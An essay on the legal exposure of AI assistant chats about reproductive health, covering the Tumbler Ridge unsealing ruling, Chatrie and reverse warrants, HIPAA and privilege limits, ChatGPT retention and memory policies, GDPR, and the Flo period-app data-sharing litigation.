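On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the killer had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California, and the chats are central to their case.

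OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep the chats sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act "applies to ChatGPT", as quoted by Lee. She set 8 December for the release and withheld little beyond advice on making explosives and other weapons.

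The court didn't hold that the Act excludes AI assistants. American courts presume that the public may see what the parties file, so a party that wants secrecy has to justify it, and OpenAI didn't. Another judge, with fuller argument on the definitions, could decide the other way. Still, lawyers who want chats from an AI company can now quote a federal ruling from Northern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

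The ruling on redactions matters more for health conversations. The plaintiffs had asked the judge to black out possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because a central issue was how ChatGPT replied to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. If a woman died of an ectopic pregnancy after an assistant told her that her pain sounded like a bad period, and her family sued, her account of her symptoms and sex life would be just as central. A court might redact her name but probably not the conversation.

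### What the Constitution adds

If the Act turns out not to cover assistants, the Fourth Amendment still limits the police. For decades the government could argue that people give up their privacy in whatever they share with a company. The Supreme Court developed this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to extend it to 127 days of a suspect's location records from his mobile phone company.

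The Court's latest decision, *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), goes further. It concerned a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify the phones near a place at a particular time. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had used one to get two hours of location data from Google. The Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that getting this data was a search, even though the data covered a short period and Okello Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share their private information in the relevant sense "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

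The holding concerns location records, but the reasoning also fits chats well. Asking an assistant about bleeding is now an ordinary use of a phone, and the text reveals more than a location record does. A prosecutor could argue that Leah chose every word she typed, whereas a phone reports its position in the background, but people also choose the words of their emails, which *Warshak* protected. A court that follows *Chatrie* will probably require a warrant for the content of chats. Pfefferkorn, writing before the decision, expected years of litigation over how it applies to AI, because many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly.

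The Constitution restrains only the government, so none of this would stop an ordinary civil subpoena. If the Act and *Chatrie* both cover assistants, the Act, not *Chatrie*, keeps plaintiffs from getting the AI company's copy. If the Act doesn't cover assistants, *Chatrie* would still limit police access to the chat, but a plaintiff under a law like House Bill 7 would face only the ordinary limits on discovery.

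### Starting from a prompt and looking for the person

Unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts with a suspect, a *reverse warrant* requires a company to identify people who were in a particular place or took a particular action. The geofence warrant in *Chatrie* is one example. In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described the first known reverse warrant involving an AI assistant, which a court in Maine had unsealed.

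Federal agents at Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of websites that shared images of child sexual abuse. While chatting online with an undercover agent, he mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts unrelated to the crime, along with the replies. The government took two of the prompts and their distinctive replies to a judge, who ordered OpenAI to identify the account. The government also asked for the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

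Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thinks this warrant was properly drawn because it targeted one person, the agents had ample evidence against him, and almost nobody else could have typed the same prompt and received the same long replies. She worries about future warrants, because if OpenAI can find the account behind one exchange, it can presumably list every account used to ask something similar.

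Police have used Google searches in this way for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* cites state decisions including *People v. Seymour* (2023), in which the Colorado Supreme Court ruled on such a *keyword warrant*. Officers had asked Google who looked up the address of a Denver house before an arson attack there killed five people. The court recognised a privacy interest in search history but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In 2025, a plurality of Pennsylvania's highest court concluded that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, a position that is harder to defend after *Chatrie*.

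In an abortion investigation, police who found fetal remains near a small town and had no suspect could ask an AI company for every account in the county that asked about misoprostol in the previous two weeks. The results would include women whose doctors had prescribed the drug for a miscarriage, patients taking it to prevent stomach ulcers, nursing students and people who had followed the news. A judge should refuse, because asking about a drug doesn't give police probable cause to suspect anyone of a crime. But judges have approved many similarly broad keyword warrants, and *Chatrie* didn't settle when a reverse warrant is valid. The majority left probable cause and the warrant's scope to the lower courts, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Lawfare reports that Google had named three account holders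 in that case, two of whom apparently had nothing to do with the robbery.

OpenAI's December 2025 rules for police require a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account or accounts, which a demand for everyone who asked about a drug doesn't do. But the policy gives Leah no rights of her own, and OpenAI could change it or a court could order the company to comply with the demand anyway. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, wants Congress to ban reverse searches by default. His proposal would at first allow only geofence warrants, for serious crimes and with a cap on how many people a company could identify.

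The number of demands for stored chats could grow quickly. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they rose to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

### Why medical confidentiality does not apply

HIPAA generally doesn't cover consumer assistants, but if Leah's clinic hired a company to run an assistant on its patient website, the law would normally cover what she typed there. If she connects her medical records to a consumer assistant, the clinic's copy keeps its HIPAA protection, but the copy she sent to the AI company generally loses it.

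For a short time HIPAA gave extra protection to abortion records. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule that barred clinics and insurers from disclosing records to help anyone investigate or punish a person over reproductive care that was lawful where it took place. Police who asked for records that might relate to such care had to sign a statement that they weren't seeking them for that purpose. Carmen Purl, a doctor with a walk-in clinic in Texas, sued, arguing that the rule interfered with her duty to report child abuse. In June 2025 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk struck down most of the rule nationwide in *Purl v. Department of Health and Human Services*, finding that the department had exceeded its powers.

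The rule never applied to AI companies, so *Purl* did not change the legal protection of Leah's chat. It did change the rules for the clinic she might travel to. HIPAA now gives that clinic's abortion records about the same protection as its other medical records, which it can disclose in response to a warrant, a court order or a grand jury subpoena, subject to any further limits in state law. A company that promised to treat reproductive chats "like medical records" would be promising less protection than most of its customers would assume.

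### Why legal privilege usually fails

A *privilege* is a rule that lets someone keep a confidential communication out of legal proceedings, even when it is relevant. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan decided what he believed was the first American case on whether privilege covers a defendant's conversations with a public AI assistant.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to work out defence arguments, which he later shared with his lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home and seized his devices and papers. These included about 31 documents recording the conversations, so the government did not need to request them from Anthropic.

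In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explains that attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. He found that Heppner's conversations with Claude lacked at least two of these elements. Claude isn't a lawyer, and that alone defeated the privilege claim. The conversations also weren't confidential, because the privacy policy Claude's users accepted let Anthropic train on their chats and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had consulted Claude to get legal advice, but Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to do so. If they had, Rakoff said, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

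Heppner also relied on the *work product* doctrine, which shields material that lawyers, or people working for them, prepare for litigation. This argument also failed because he had acted on his own initiative. Another federal court reached the opposite result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs with Rakoff's decision. A Michigan judge protected material that a plaintiff without a lawyer had prepared with ChatGPT for a civil case, treating the assistant as a tool rather than an outsider to whom the plaintiff had given secrets.

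The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who represents herself does the work a lawyer would do, and the federal rules for civil cases protect what a party prepares for trial as well as what her lawyer prepares. Neither decision would protect Leah's three questions, because she typed them to find out whether she was in danger, when no lawsuit was in prospect. If police later contacted her and she asked an assistant to help her write an account for her lawyer, *Heppner* suggests that prosecutors could obtain the account unless the lawyer had asked her to use the assistant.

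The judge's point about confidentiality is the only one an AI company can address. A policy against training on chats, and against disclosing them unless the law requires it, would weaken that part of the reasoning, but the assistant still wouldn't be a lawyer or a doctor.

### The argument over an AI privilege

Altman has asked for a new rule on legal privilege for AI chats. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that conversations with a therapist or a lawyer are privileged, but "We haven't figured that out yet for when you talk to ChatGPT", according to SOFX's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2025).

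The best support for him is a 1996 Supreme Court decision, *Jaffee v. Redmond*, which created a privilege for psychotherapy in the federal courts. The Court reasoned that therapy works only if patients speak freely, and that without a privilege they would never say many of the things litigants want to use, so courts would lose little evidence by protecting what they say. The same could hold for Leah. If fear of a prosecutor makes her not mention the pills, the assistant gives her worse advice and the prosecutor gets no evidence.

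However, hundreds of millions of people already ask assistants about their health with no legal privilege. For most subjects, the evidence would exist without a privilege, and granting one would only hide it. The argument that a privilege encourages candour is much stronger for abortion, the main subject that made women wary in Kaleva and colleagues' interviews.

Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, makes a different objection, that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. An AI company has no professional licence that it could lose. This is a good reason not to extend the lawyer's privilege to a chatbot, but a less convincing reason why a legislature couldn't impose such duties on AI companies and grant a privilege in return.

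The cases provide the strongest evidence against a broad privilege. Such a privilege could have kept the Homeland Security agents from using the administrator's other conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the user is dead and OpenAI, the defendant, asked for secrecy. If OpenAI could assert a privilege on a dead user's behalf, it could withhold evidence of what its own product said. A workable privilege would have to belong to the user or her family and give the company no right to invoke it for its own benefit.

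Even a well-drafted privilege might not apply in the courts where Leah needs it. Abortion prosecutions take place in state courts, which apply their own rules of evidence, and a legislature that has banned abortion is unlikely to protect conversations about it. Texas doesn't recognise a doctor-patient privilege in criminal cases, apart from one for people in voluntary treatment for drug or alcohol abuse. Congress could probably write a rule that binds state courts, as it has for certain road-safety records, but a privilege covering abortion would be much harder to pass.

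Amending the Stored Communications Act to clearly cover AI assistants would be a smaller step and probably a more useful one. It would require a warrant for content and stop civil subpoenas to the AI company, while still letting police pursue the man in the Maine case. Pell and Salgado have proposed a wider overhaul, which would also let defendants exclude content that the government obtained in violation of certain parts of the Act. The Act currently offers no such remedy, so a defendant who wants content excluded has to show that the police also violated the Constitution. No amendment to the Act would affect an officer holding Leah's unlocked phone.

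## Deciding what to store: history, deletion and memory

A company served with a warrant can hand over only the records that exist when the warrant arrives. Courts may need years to settle how the Stored Communications Act applies to AI assistants, but an AI company can decide for itself how many copies of Leah's three questions to make and when to delete them.

### Where one chat can persist

Leah can see one copy of her chat, in the app's sidebar. The AI company may hold several others, some of which outlast the one she can see. ChatGPT is a useful example because OpenAI publicly describes most of the copies it keeps, mainly in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *Memory in ChatGPT* and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

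| Copy | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- |
| Visible history | Until Leah deletes the chat (archiving only hides it) |
| Deletion queue | Up to 30 days after she deletes it |
| Safety and abuse records | No stated limit if OpenAI has banned the account or the content |
| Training data | Deleting the chat doesn't reach text that OpenAI has already separated from her account |
| Files saved to her Library | Until she deletes them separately |
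| Saved memory | Until she deletes it separately, and up to 30 more days in logs |
| Backups | Up to 30 extra days for deleted Library files in workplace accounts, with no separate figure for chats |

An ordinary chat never expires. If Leah types her questions and forgets about them, OpenAI will still have them in three years.

How long a company keeps a safety copy depends on whether its software flags the chat. To enforce their usage policies, Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to deletion. In 2025, Anthropic's policy let it keep flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its software gives them for up to seven. Leah doesn't break the usage policy by asking how much bleeding is dangerous. But a filter meant to catch illegal sales of prescription drugs could flag a question about where to order misoprostol, and the company would then keep the most sensitive chat the longest.

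Under the Europe policy, OpenAI can use a chat to improve its models if the user's training setting is on or if she gives feedback. Leah could easily overlook the second condition, switch training off and still let OpenAI use the conversation by tapping thumbs-down on a bad answer. OpenAI may then de-identify the text by removing names and other identifying details, and cut its link to her account. Police who asked for her account wouldn't get that copy, but someone who came across it might still recognise her if she had mentioned her town, the clinic and the date of the drive.

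Files and titles can also remain after a chat is deleted. If Leah uploads a photo of the pill packet, ChatGPT may save it to her Library, where it stays after she deletes the chat. The Mac app can store chat titles on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. ChatGPT usually bases the title on the subject of the conversation, so someone using the computer could learn from the title alone that she had asked about bleeding after misoprostol.

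### How five companies compare

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six American companies as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents. The details have changed since, but users still have to read several pages to find out how their chats are handled.

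| Company and assistant | If the user does nothing | If she deletes the chat or uses a temporary mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | The chat stays | Up to 30 days in either case |
| Anthropic, Claude | The chat stays | Up to 30 days after deletion, and about 30 days for an incognito chat |
| Google, Gemini | Erased after 18 months (2025 default) | Up to 72 hours for a temporary chat, but up to three years for any chat a human reviewer has seen |
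| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Erased after 18 months (2025 default) | She can delete it sooner |
| Meta, Meta AI | No fixed period | No fixed period |

Google and Microsoft may have changed their defaults since 2025. Anthropic's 30-day limit comes from *How long do you store my data?* The Meta row follows the company's general privacy policy, under which Meta decides retention case by case, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

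An earlier version of the same Anthropic page, from October 2025, sets a much longer retention period of up to five years for users who allow training. This covers old chats that a user resumes as well as new ones. If Leah agreed to training in March and then resumed a January conversation, the five-year limit would apply to the January messages too.

Google's automatic deletion after 18 months protects people who forget to delete their chats, which OpenAI's rules don't do. Google's limit would have made no difference in the Nebraska case, where the warrant came within weeks.

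Leah could also have asked her questions in a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that such chats don't appear in her history, train models or create memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The main benefit is that once she leaves the chat, neither she nor anyone who picks up her phone, such as a police officer or a former partner, can reopen it. A temporary chat offers little protection against a warrant that reaches the company in the first month.

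A user can lose these protections by accident. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which can be used for memory and training, depending on her settings. She must also choose between a personalised and an unpersonalised version before her first message, an option Notebookcheck dates to late August 2026. The personalised version saves no new memories but can read old ones, so a pregnancy she mentioned in May could come up in a temporary chat in September.

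Locking a chat in ChatGPT suits someone who wants to keep the conversation. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) described a feature that hides a saved chat from the sidebar, the history and search results. This could keep a curious husband from finding the chat, but the company still holds the text. Locking also doesn't remove anything ChatGPT had already saved to memory from the chat.

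### How health chats lost their separate treatment

In January 2026 OpenAI opened a dedicated health space (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the company did not train its foundation models on the chats, files or memories in that space, and the memories stayed inside it.

In July, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's separate health space with a feature that works in any chat. It reported that, among people with access to the space, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place elsewhere in ChatGPT. It also promised not to train its models on connected medical records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training setting.

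OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out using connected records to improve OpenAI's models, but it now lets the company use chats that refer to those records, and content derived from them, if the user's settings allow it. In July, ChatGPT also asked by default before using connected health information. By late November, the default had become "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*.

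In July, EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) reproduced a warning that the company could update its terms at any time. OpenAI's promise about training lasted just under four months. A user who relied on that promise in August would have had to spot the revised notice in November and change a setting to keep the same protection.

The newer feature also creates records that the old one may not have. It keeps a profile of a user's active conditions, current medications and family history, partly from synced records and partly from what she tells it. If a clinic's records showed Leah's pregnancy and she asked ChatGPT to mark it as no longer current, the assistant would confirm the change in the conversation, leaving a dated note that the pregnancy had ended. Disconnecting the clinic deletes the synced data from OpenAI's systems within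 30 days, but not information already in her chats.

### A deletion timeline

Suppose Leah asks her questions on day 0 in a regular ChatGPT conversation with memory on. ChatGPT saves a note that she is nine weeks pregnant. She also uploads a photo of the pills, which ChatGPT puts in her Library. On day 10 she deletes the chat. It disappears from her phone at once, and OpenAI has until day 40 to erase its own copy.

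Police, who know about her from a relative, then send OpenAI a preservation request.

| Record | Request on day 25 | Request on day 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chat in her visible history | Gone | Gone |
| OpenAI's copy of the chat | Probably still in the queue | Gone, unless OpenAI flagged it or had to keep it |
| The memory of the pregnancy | Still there | Still there |
| The photo in her Library | Still there | Still there |
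| Log-in times, IP addresses and payment details | Very likely still there | Very likely still there |

The answer for day 25 is only "probably" because the company may erase the chat before the 30-day maximum. If the copy still exists, the request requires the company to keep it for 90 days, until day 115, and one renewal extends that to day 205. Leah's chat could then be kept for more than five months past its scheduled erasure before any judge has looked at the case. Police would still need a warrant to read it.

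By day 45 the questions are gone, but an investigator can still learn much of the same information from the memory. If Leah finds and deletes the memory that day, OpenAI may keep a log of it until day 75.

A temporary chat would have protected her better in most of these respects. It would have left nothing in her history or the assistant's memory, and the company would have deleted its copy by day 30 without her doing anything. But the company might still have had that copy when the request came on day 25.

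A request to delete data can itself leave a record. Under OpenAI's European policy, the company keeps an audit record when someone formally asks it to erase their personal data, so that it can show it complied. A prosecutor might use that record to show that a woman tried to erase data ten days after an abortion.

These deletion dates don't apply if a court orders a company to stop deleting data. In 2025, a judge gave OpenAI such an order in a lawsuit over news articles, and OpenAI said it was complying while challenging it.

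### How memory is written and reused

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. During a conversation, the model could save a line such as "User is vegetarian" because the user had asked or because the detail seemed likely to be useful later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, named after that process, describes the much stronger version that began replacing the list in June 2026. This version learns from many conversations at once and keeps a running summary of the user without being asked to remember anything.

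When she later asks a question, ChatGPT looks for remembered details that might improve the answer, and it may use them to word a web search. Some replies include a list of sources showing which past chats or memories contributed, though the list may be incomplete.

Memory is often helpful, for example when it lets an assistant give a vegetarian vegetarian recipes. But if Leah asks for party food while her sister is reading over her shoulder, the assistant might use what it remembers to suggest a menu without soft cheese and explain that pregnant women should avoid it.

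Two of the controls do less than their names suggest:

- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up. It doesn't delete the chat, file or email that the information came from.
- Turning memory off leaves past chats in place. If Leah turns it on again next year, the system may create new memories from those old chats.

The newer system also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This is useful for travel plans, but if the system treated a pregnancy the same way, it would eventually have to replace "is nine weeks pregnant" with a note that recorded how the pregnancy ended. OpenAI's three goals for memory are to carry useful facts forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. None of them covers whether the system should have left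 a fact out.

A memory is also weaker evidence than a chat because the software writes it and the user may never have read it. A jury might not see it that way. If Leah had asked about gestational limits for a friend, the software could still have recorded that she was planning to travel for an abortion.

### Whether memory raises the risk

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) is the largest study of health details in ChatGPT's memory. It uses 179,057 conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. Brazil and Nigeria punish most abortions, so some of these users face a legal risk like Leah's.

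Software first masked names, places and phone numbers. A language model, Llama 3.3, then read each user's messages and scored every conversation's privacy risk from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A score of 4 meant the conversation included details such as the name of a hospital or doctor. A score of 5 meant it included a patient number or a stigmatised condition, including reproductive health, mental illness, HIV and drug use. The researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

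Personal health data appeared in 21.31% of conversations, and 3.62% received a high or extreme score. The model was instructed to treat anyone who mentioned a symptom or drug as talking about herself unless she said otherwise, so the 21.31% probably includes some people asking on behalf of a parent or friend. The masking tends to lower the 3.62%, because it removed some of the clinic names that earn a high score.

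The researchers also examined 7,051 entries in the older saved-memory list, from the 766 users who had any, and searched the message just before each entry for words such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu. They found no such request before 95.36% of the entries. The search would have missed a request in Hausa, but that can't account for many of the cases. ChatGPT sometimes announces that it has updated its memory, so users may know about some entries they didn't request, but the notice did not always appear in the researchers' own trials.

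That part of the study is convincing. Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory raises the privacy risk because it disproportionately keeps the most sensitive details, but their figures don't support this. Some of the percentages below come from their published counts.

| Measure | Conversations | Memory entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placed in a health category | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Scored above "no risk" | 21.1% | 18.3% |
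| Scored high or extreme | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health items | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of all items | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Symptoms, as a share of all items | 3.4% | 1.8% |

High-risk content makes up the same share of memory entries as of conversations. The errors found by hand-checking were mostly between scores 3 and 4, where high risk begins, so even a modest gap would have been hard to trust. The 41.1% is less alarming than it looks because the model scored more than half of those memory entries as "no risk". Most were details like age or occupation. Stigmatised conditions make up a smaller share of health entries in memory than of health conversations, but about the same share of all memory entries as of all conversations. Temporary symptoms, which the researchers say memory turns into permanent traits, are half as common in memory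 as in conversations.

Shares are a poor test because the two columns cover different things. A better study would check whether each conversation that mentioned something sensitive led to a memory. In the published counts, the model scored 6,532 conversations but only 256 memory entries as high or extreme risk, so at most roughly one risky conversation in 25 led to a risky memory. ChatGPT's documentation at one time said that ChatGPT had been trained not to save sensitive information unprompted. The low ratio may reflect that training, or ChatGPT may simply have saved few memories of any kind.

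Memory can still make things worse for the people it does affect. A line about opioid treatment, one of the disguised examples in the paper, stays after the user deletes the chat it came from. It is also much easier to find. Half of the users had typed at least 427 messages, while those with any memories had about nine entries each, so an investigator looking for a pregnancy could read the memory list in a minute instead of searching hundreds of messages. A warrant that names Leah's account doesn't raise the danger Zaman and Hoque stress, that memories could reveal who an anonymous user is, because the company already knows who she is.

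All of this describes the older system. By September 2026, ChatGPT showed users a summary by default instead of the list, and as far as the researchers could tell, the data users can export no longer included their memories. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily repeat the study on the system most people now use. The newer memory probably holds more, because OpenAI built it to pick up context that users never asked it to save.

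### Why companies keep records

Some reasons for keeping chats are good. People like to return to old conversations, and someone managing a high-risk pregnancy may want to keep nine months of them. Companies want training data. The more serious arguments are about safety and accountability.

One reason to keep chat logs is that threats can build up slowly. A question about a school's opening hours looks harmless until someone reads it next to the same user's question about ammunition from the week before. A company that deleted every chat daily couldn't make that connection.

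Another reason to keep chat logs is that investigators may need them as evidence after a tragedy. Chat logs informed Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, and they are central to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. If OpenAI had erased everything from the killer's banned account after 30 days, the families would have had far less evidence of what the company knew and when.

Companies also need records to defend themselves. If a user's family says that an assistant encouraged her to ignore severe pain, the log is the best evidence of whether it did. A company that expects a lawsuit is also legally required to keep the relevant records, even if its normal schedule would erase them.

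These arguments are strongest for a small number of chats. Because OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge account, a rule to keep flagged material for a year or two would have preserved the evidence without keeping Leah's chat or those of several hundred million other people. Software can check a message for threats as it arrives, and 30 days of history is enough to connect one week's messages with the next. Someone who plans an attack over six months might go undetected, which is a real drawback of deleting early.

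A bad medical answer is harder to deal with because it wouldn't trigger a threat filter. If a woman died after such an answer, her family might take months to discover that she had asked an assistant. A company that deleted unsaved chats after 30 days would by then have erased the proof of its own mistake. Safety advocates are right to be suspicious, because a short retention period protects the company as well as the user. The best solution is to let users keep or download any conversation they choose, and to let a user's family ask the company to hold her records before they have found a lawyer, though some evidence would still disappear.

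A company can't leak or hand over a chat that it has erased. American law generally lets companies adopt deletion schedules partly for this reason. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court said that businesses commonly use such policies to keep information from others, including the government, and that following a valid one is not wrongful in ordinary circumstances.

### Health data under European law

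Unlike American law, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health by default. Article 9 allows only a short list of exceptions. The most likely one for a chatbot is the user's explicit consent. Another covers data needed for legal claims.

The EU definition of health data is broad. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice decided that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online count as health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. On that reasoning, a question about how to take misoprostol would probably count too.

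OpenAI's June 2026 policy for Europe relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training models on users' content and, in part, for personalising the service. Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception for legitimate interests, so a company that processes health data also needs one of the exceptions the article does allow, such as explicit consent. It is hard to argue that a user gave explicit consent when a memory system saves her pregnancy without asking, unless she clearly agreed to that when she turned memory on.

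The GDPR also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and it gives people a right to have their data erased. Both rules have exceptions for records that another law requires the company to keep. The regulation doesn't stop police or prosecutors from demanding data. In Poland, where helping someone else end a pregnancy is usually a crime, a prosecutor could demand a chat under criminal procedure law. European law mainly limits how much data the company should still have when such a demand arrives.

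### Choosing the defaults

A short default retention period would protect the most people, because most users never change their settings. A company could erase ordinary chats after 30 days unless the user saves them, and keep flagged chats longer, up to a published limit. Some users would be angry to lose conversations they later wanted. But automatic expiry has an advantage over manual deletion, because a prosecutor can present a user's decision to delete a chat as a sign of guilt, and he can't do that with a schedule that erases everyone's chats.

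The company could also erase deleted chats sooner. If OpenAI erased them within 72 hours, the limit Google set for Gemini's temporary chats, Leah's would be gone by day 13 and the request on day 25 would yield only leftover data. Engineers may need longer than that to clear every backup, and a stalker who deletes his messages would gain the same protection. A company could reasonably choose a week.

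A *health-specific setting* has practical drawbacks. OpenAI's experience suggests that people won't move to a separate space to ask about their health, so the setting would have to follow the subject of the conversation. That requires software to recognise and label the subject, and the label itself becomes a sensitive record. Police without a suspect would want a list of accounts whose chats were tagged "abortion". A company that uses such a setting should cover all health topics together, act on the chat without storing the label, and include drug use in pregnancy, which figures in far more prosecutions than abortion does.

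The easiest improvement would be for a company to stop its assistant from remembering pregnancies, pregnancy losses, abortions, periods and contraception unless the user asks it to. An assistant that has forgotten a pregnancy may recommend ibuprofen or an acne drug that causes birth defects, but it can reduce that danger by asking about pregnancy whenever the answer matters, as a pharmacist would. Ideally, a user who asks the assistant to remember a pregnancy would also set a date for deleting that memory.

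Zaman and Hoque suggest showing a notice with an undo button whenever the system saves a health detail. This would help with a detail like high blood pressure. For reproductive facts, the notice comes slightly too late because the system has already saved them, and on a shared screen it could cause harm by revealing them to someone else.

The rule would have to cover the running summary and the retrieval of old chats as well as the list of saved notes, or the assistant could still use the fact. Deleting a chat should also delete any information the system derived from it. A company could test this before each release with a few hundred accounts. Testers would mention a pregnancy in one chat, delete the chat, wait until the purge date, then ask for party food ideas and check whether the assistant still leaves out soft cheese, as it might for someone who is pregnant.

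## Sharing data with third parties: lessons from period-tracking apps

Even if an AI company erases Leah's chat on schedule, code on its website may already have sent part of the conversation to another firm. Period-tracking apps had this problem years before ChatGPT. Flo, one of the most popular, promised to keep users' answers private while software in the app passed many of them to Facebook. That led to a federal settlement, a class action and a jury verdict, and the case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, isn't over.

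### How answers in Flo reached Facebook

Flo, which launched in 2015, predicts a user's next period and fertile days and can track a pregnancy. Like most apps, it contained *software development kits*, ready-made components that other companies supply. Facebook's kit measured how people used an app and helped the developer target advertisements. Flo also contained kits from Google and two analytics firms, Flurry and AppsFlyer.

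In the versions of Flo at issue, a new user had to complete a short survey before she could see her calendar. Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tested those versions for the women who later sued. He found that each tap on "Next" made Flo's code log an *event*, with a name such as R_CHOOSE_GOAL and a value such as GOAL:GET_PREGNANT. The event triggered code written by Facebook, which added identifiers for the phone and sent everything to Facebook's servers before the user could notice. The table follows his testimony as the US District Court for the Northern District of California described it in its *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025).

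| What the user did | What Facebook received |
| --- | --- |
| Chose a goal | Whether she wanted to get pregnant, was tracking her cycle or (in later versions) was already pregnant |
| Answered questions about her last period and the usual length of her period and cycle | Only whether she knew each answer |
| Gave her year of birth | Her age and an age range |
| Reached the calendar | The day of her cycle, such as 16, and a label such as "ordinary" or "pregnancy" |
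| Nothing | Identifiers for her phone and for advertising |

Facebook could work out the date of her last period from the calendar, though it didn't get the date from the survey. If she opened the calendar on 20 June and Facebook received day 16, her period had started on 5 June. The identifiers let Facebook match these facts to a profile, and the kit collected them even from women who had no Facebook account.

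Developers choose their own event names, and Flo's were needlessly descriptive. If Flo had used a name like "question 1, option 2", its staff would have understood the event just as well, but Facebook would have learned very little from it.

One version of Flo's privacy policy excluded cycles, pregnancy and symptoms from the data the company might share with vendors. Another document promised, "Third parties will not have access to our survey results." Flo benefited from the arrangement because it aimed some of its Facebook advertisements at groups of people defined by the events.

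### Who settled and who lost

*The Wall Street Journal* exposed the sharing in February 2019, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then accused Flo of misleading its users. According to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*, Flo had stopped sending the data in early 2019, and its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to notify users and get permission before sharing their health information again. Flo paid no fine, and the settlement did not bind or penalize the companies that had received the data.

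Users brought a class action against both Flo and the companies that received the data. The court's order shows that Meta was the only defendant left when the jury decided, although some accounts say that Flo refused to settle and lost at trial.

| Defendant | Outcome | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AppsFlyer | The users dropped their claims early on | None |
| Flurry | Settled before trial | $3.5 million |
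| Google | Settled about two weeks before trial | $48 million |
| Flo | Settled on 31 July 2025, in the trial's second week | $8 million |
| Meta | Lost the jury verdict on 1 August 2025 | Not yet known |

Flo settled after Judge James Donato told the users that one of their claims had "an insurmountable problem". The claim relied on California's medical confidentiality law, but the users' evidence didn't fit the law's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. So even in a state with strong privacy laws, medical confidentiality law was a poor fit for a consumer app, just as HIPAA is for a consumer assistant. Flo Health stressed that it admitted no wrongdoing and said the claims had always lacked merit.

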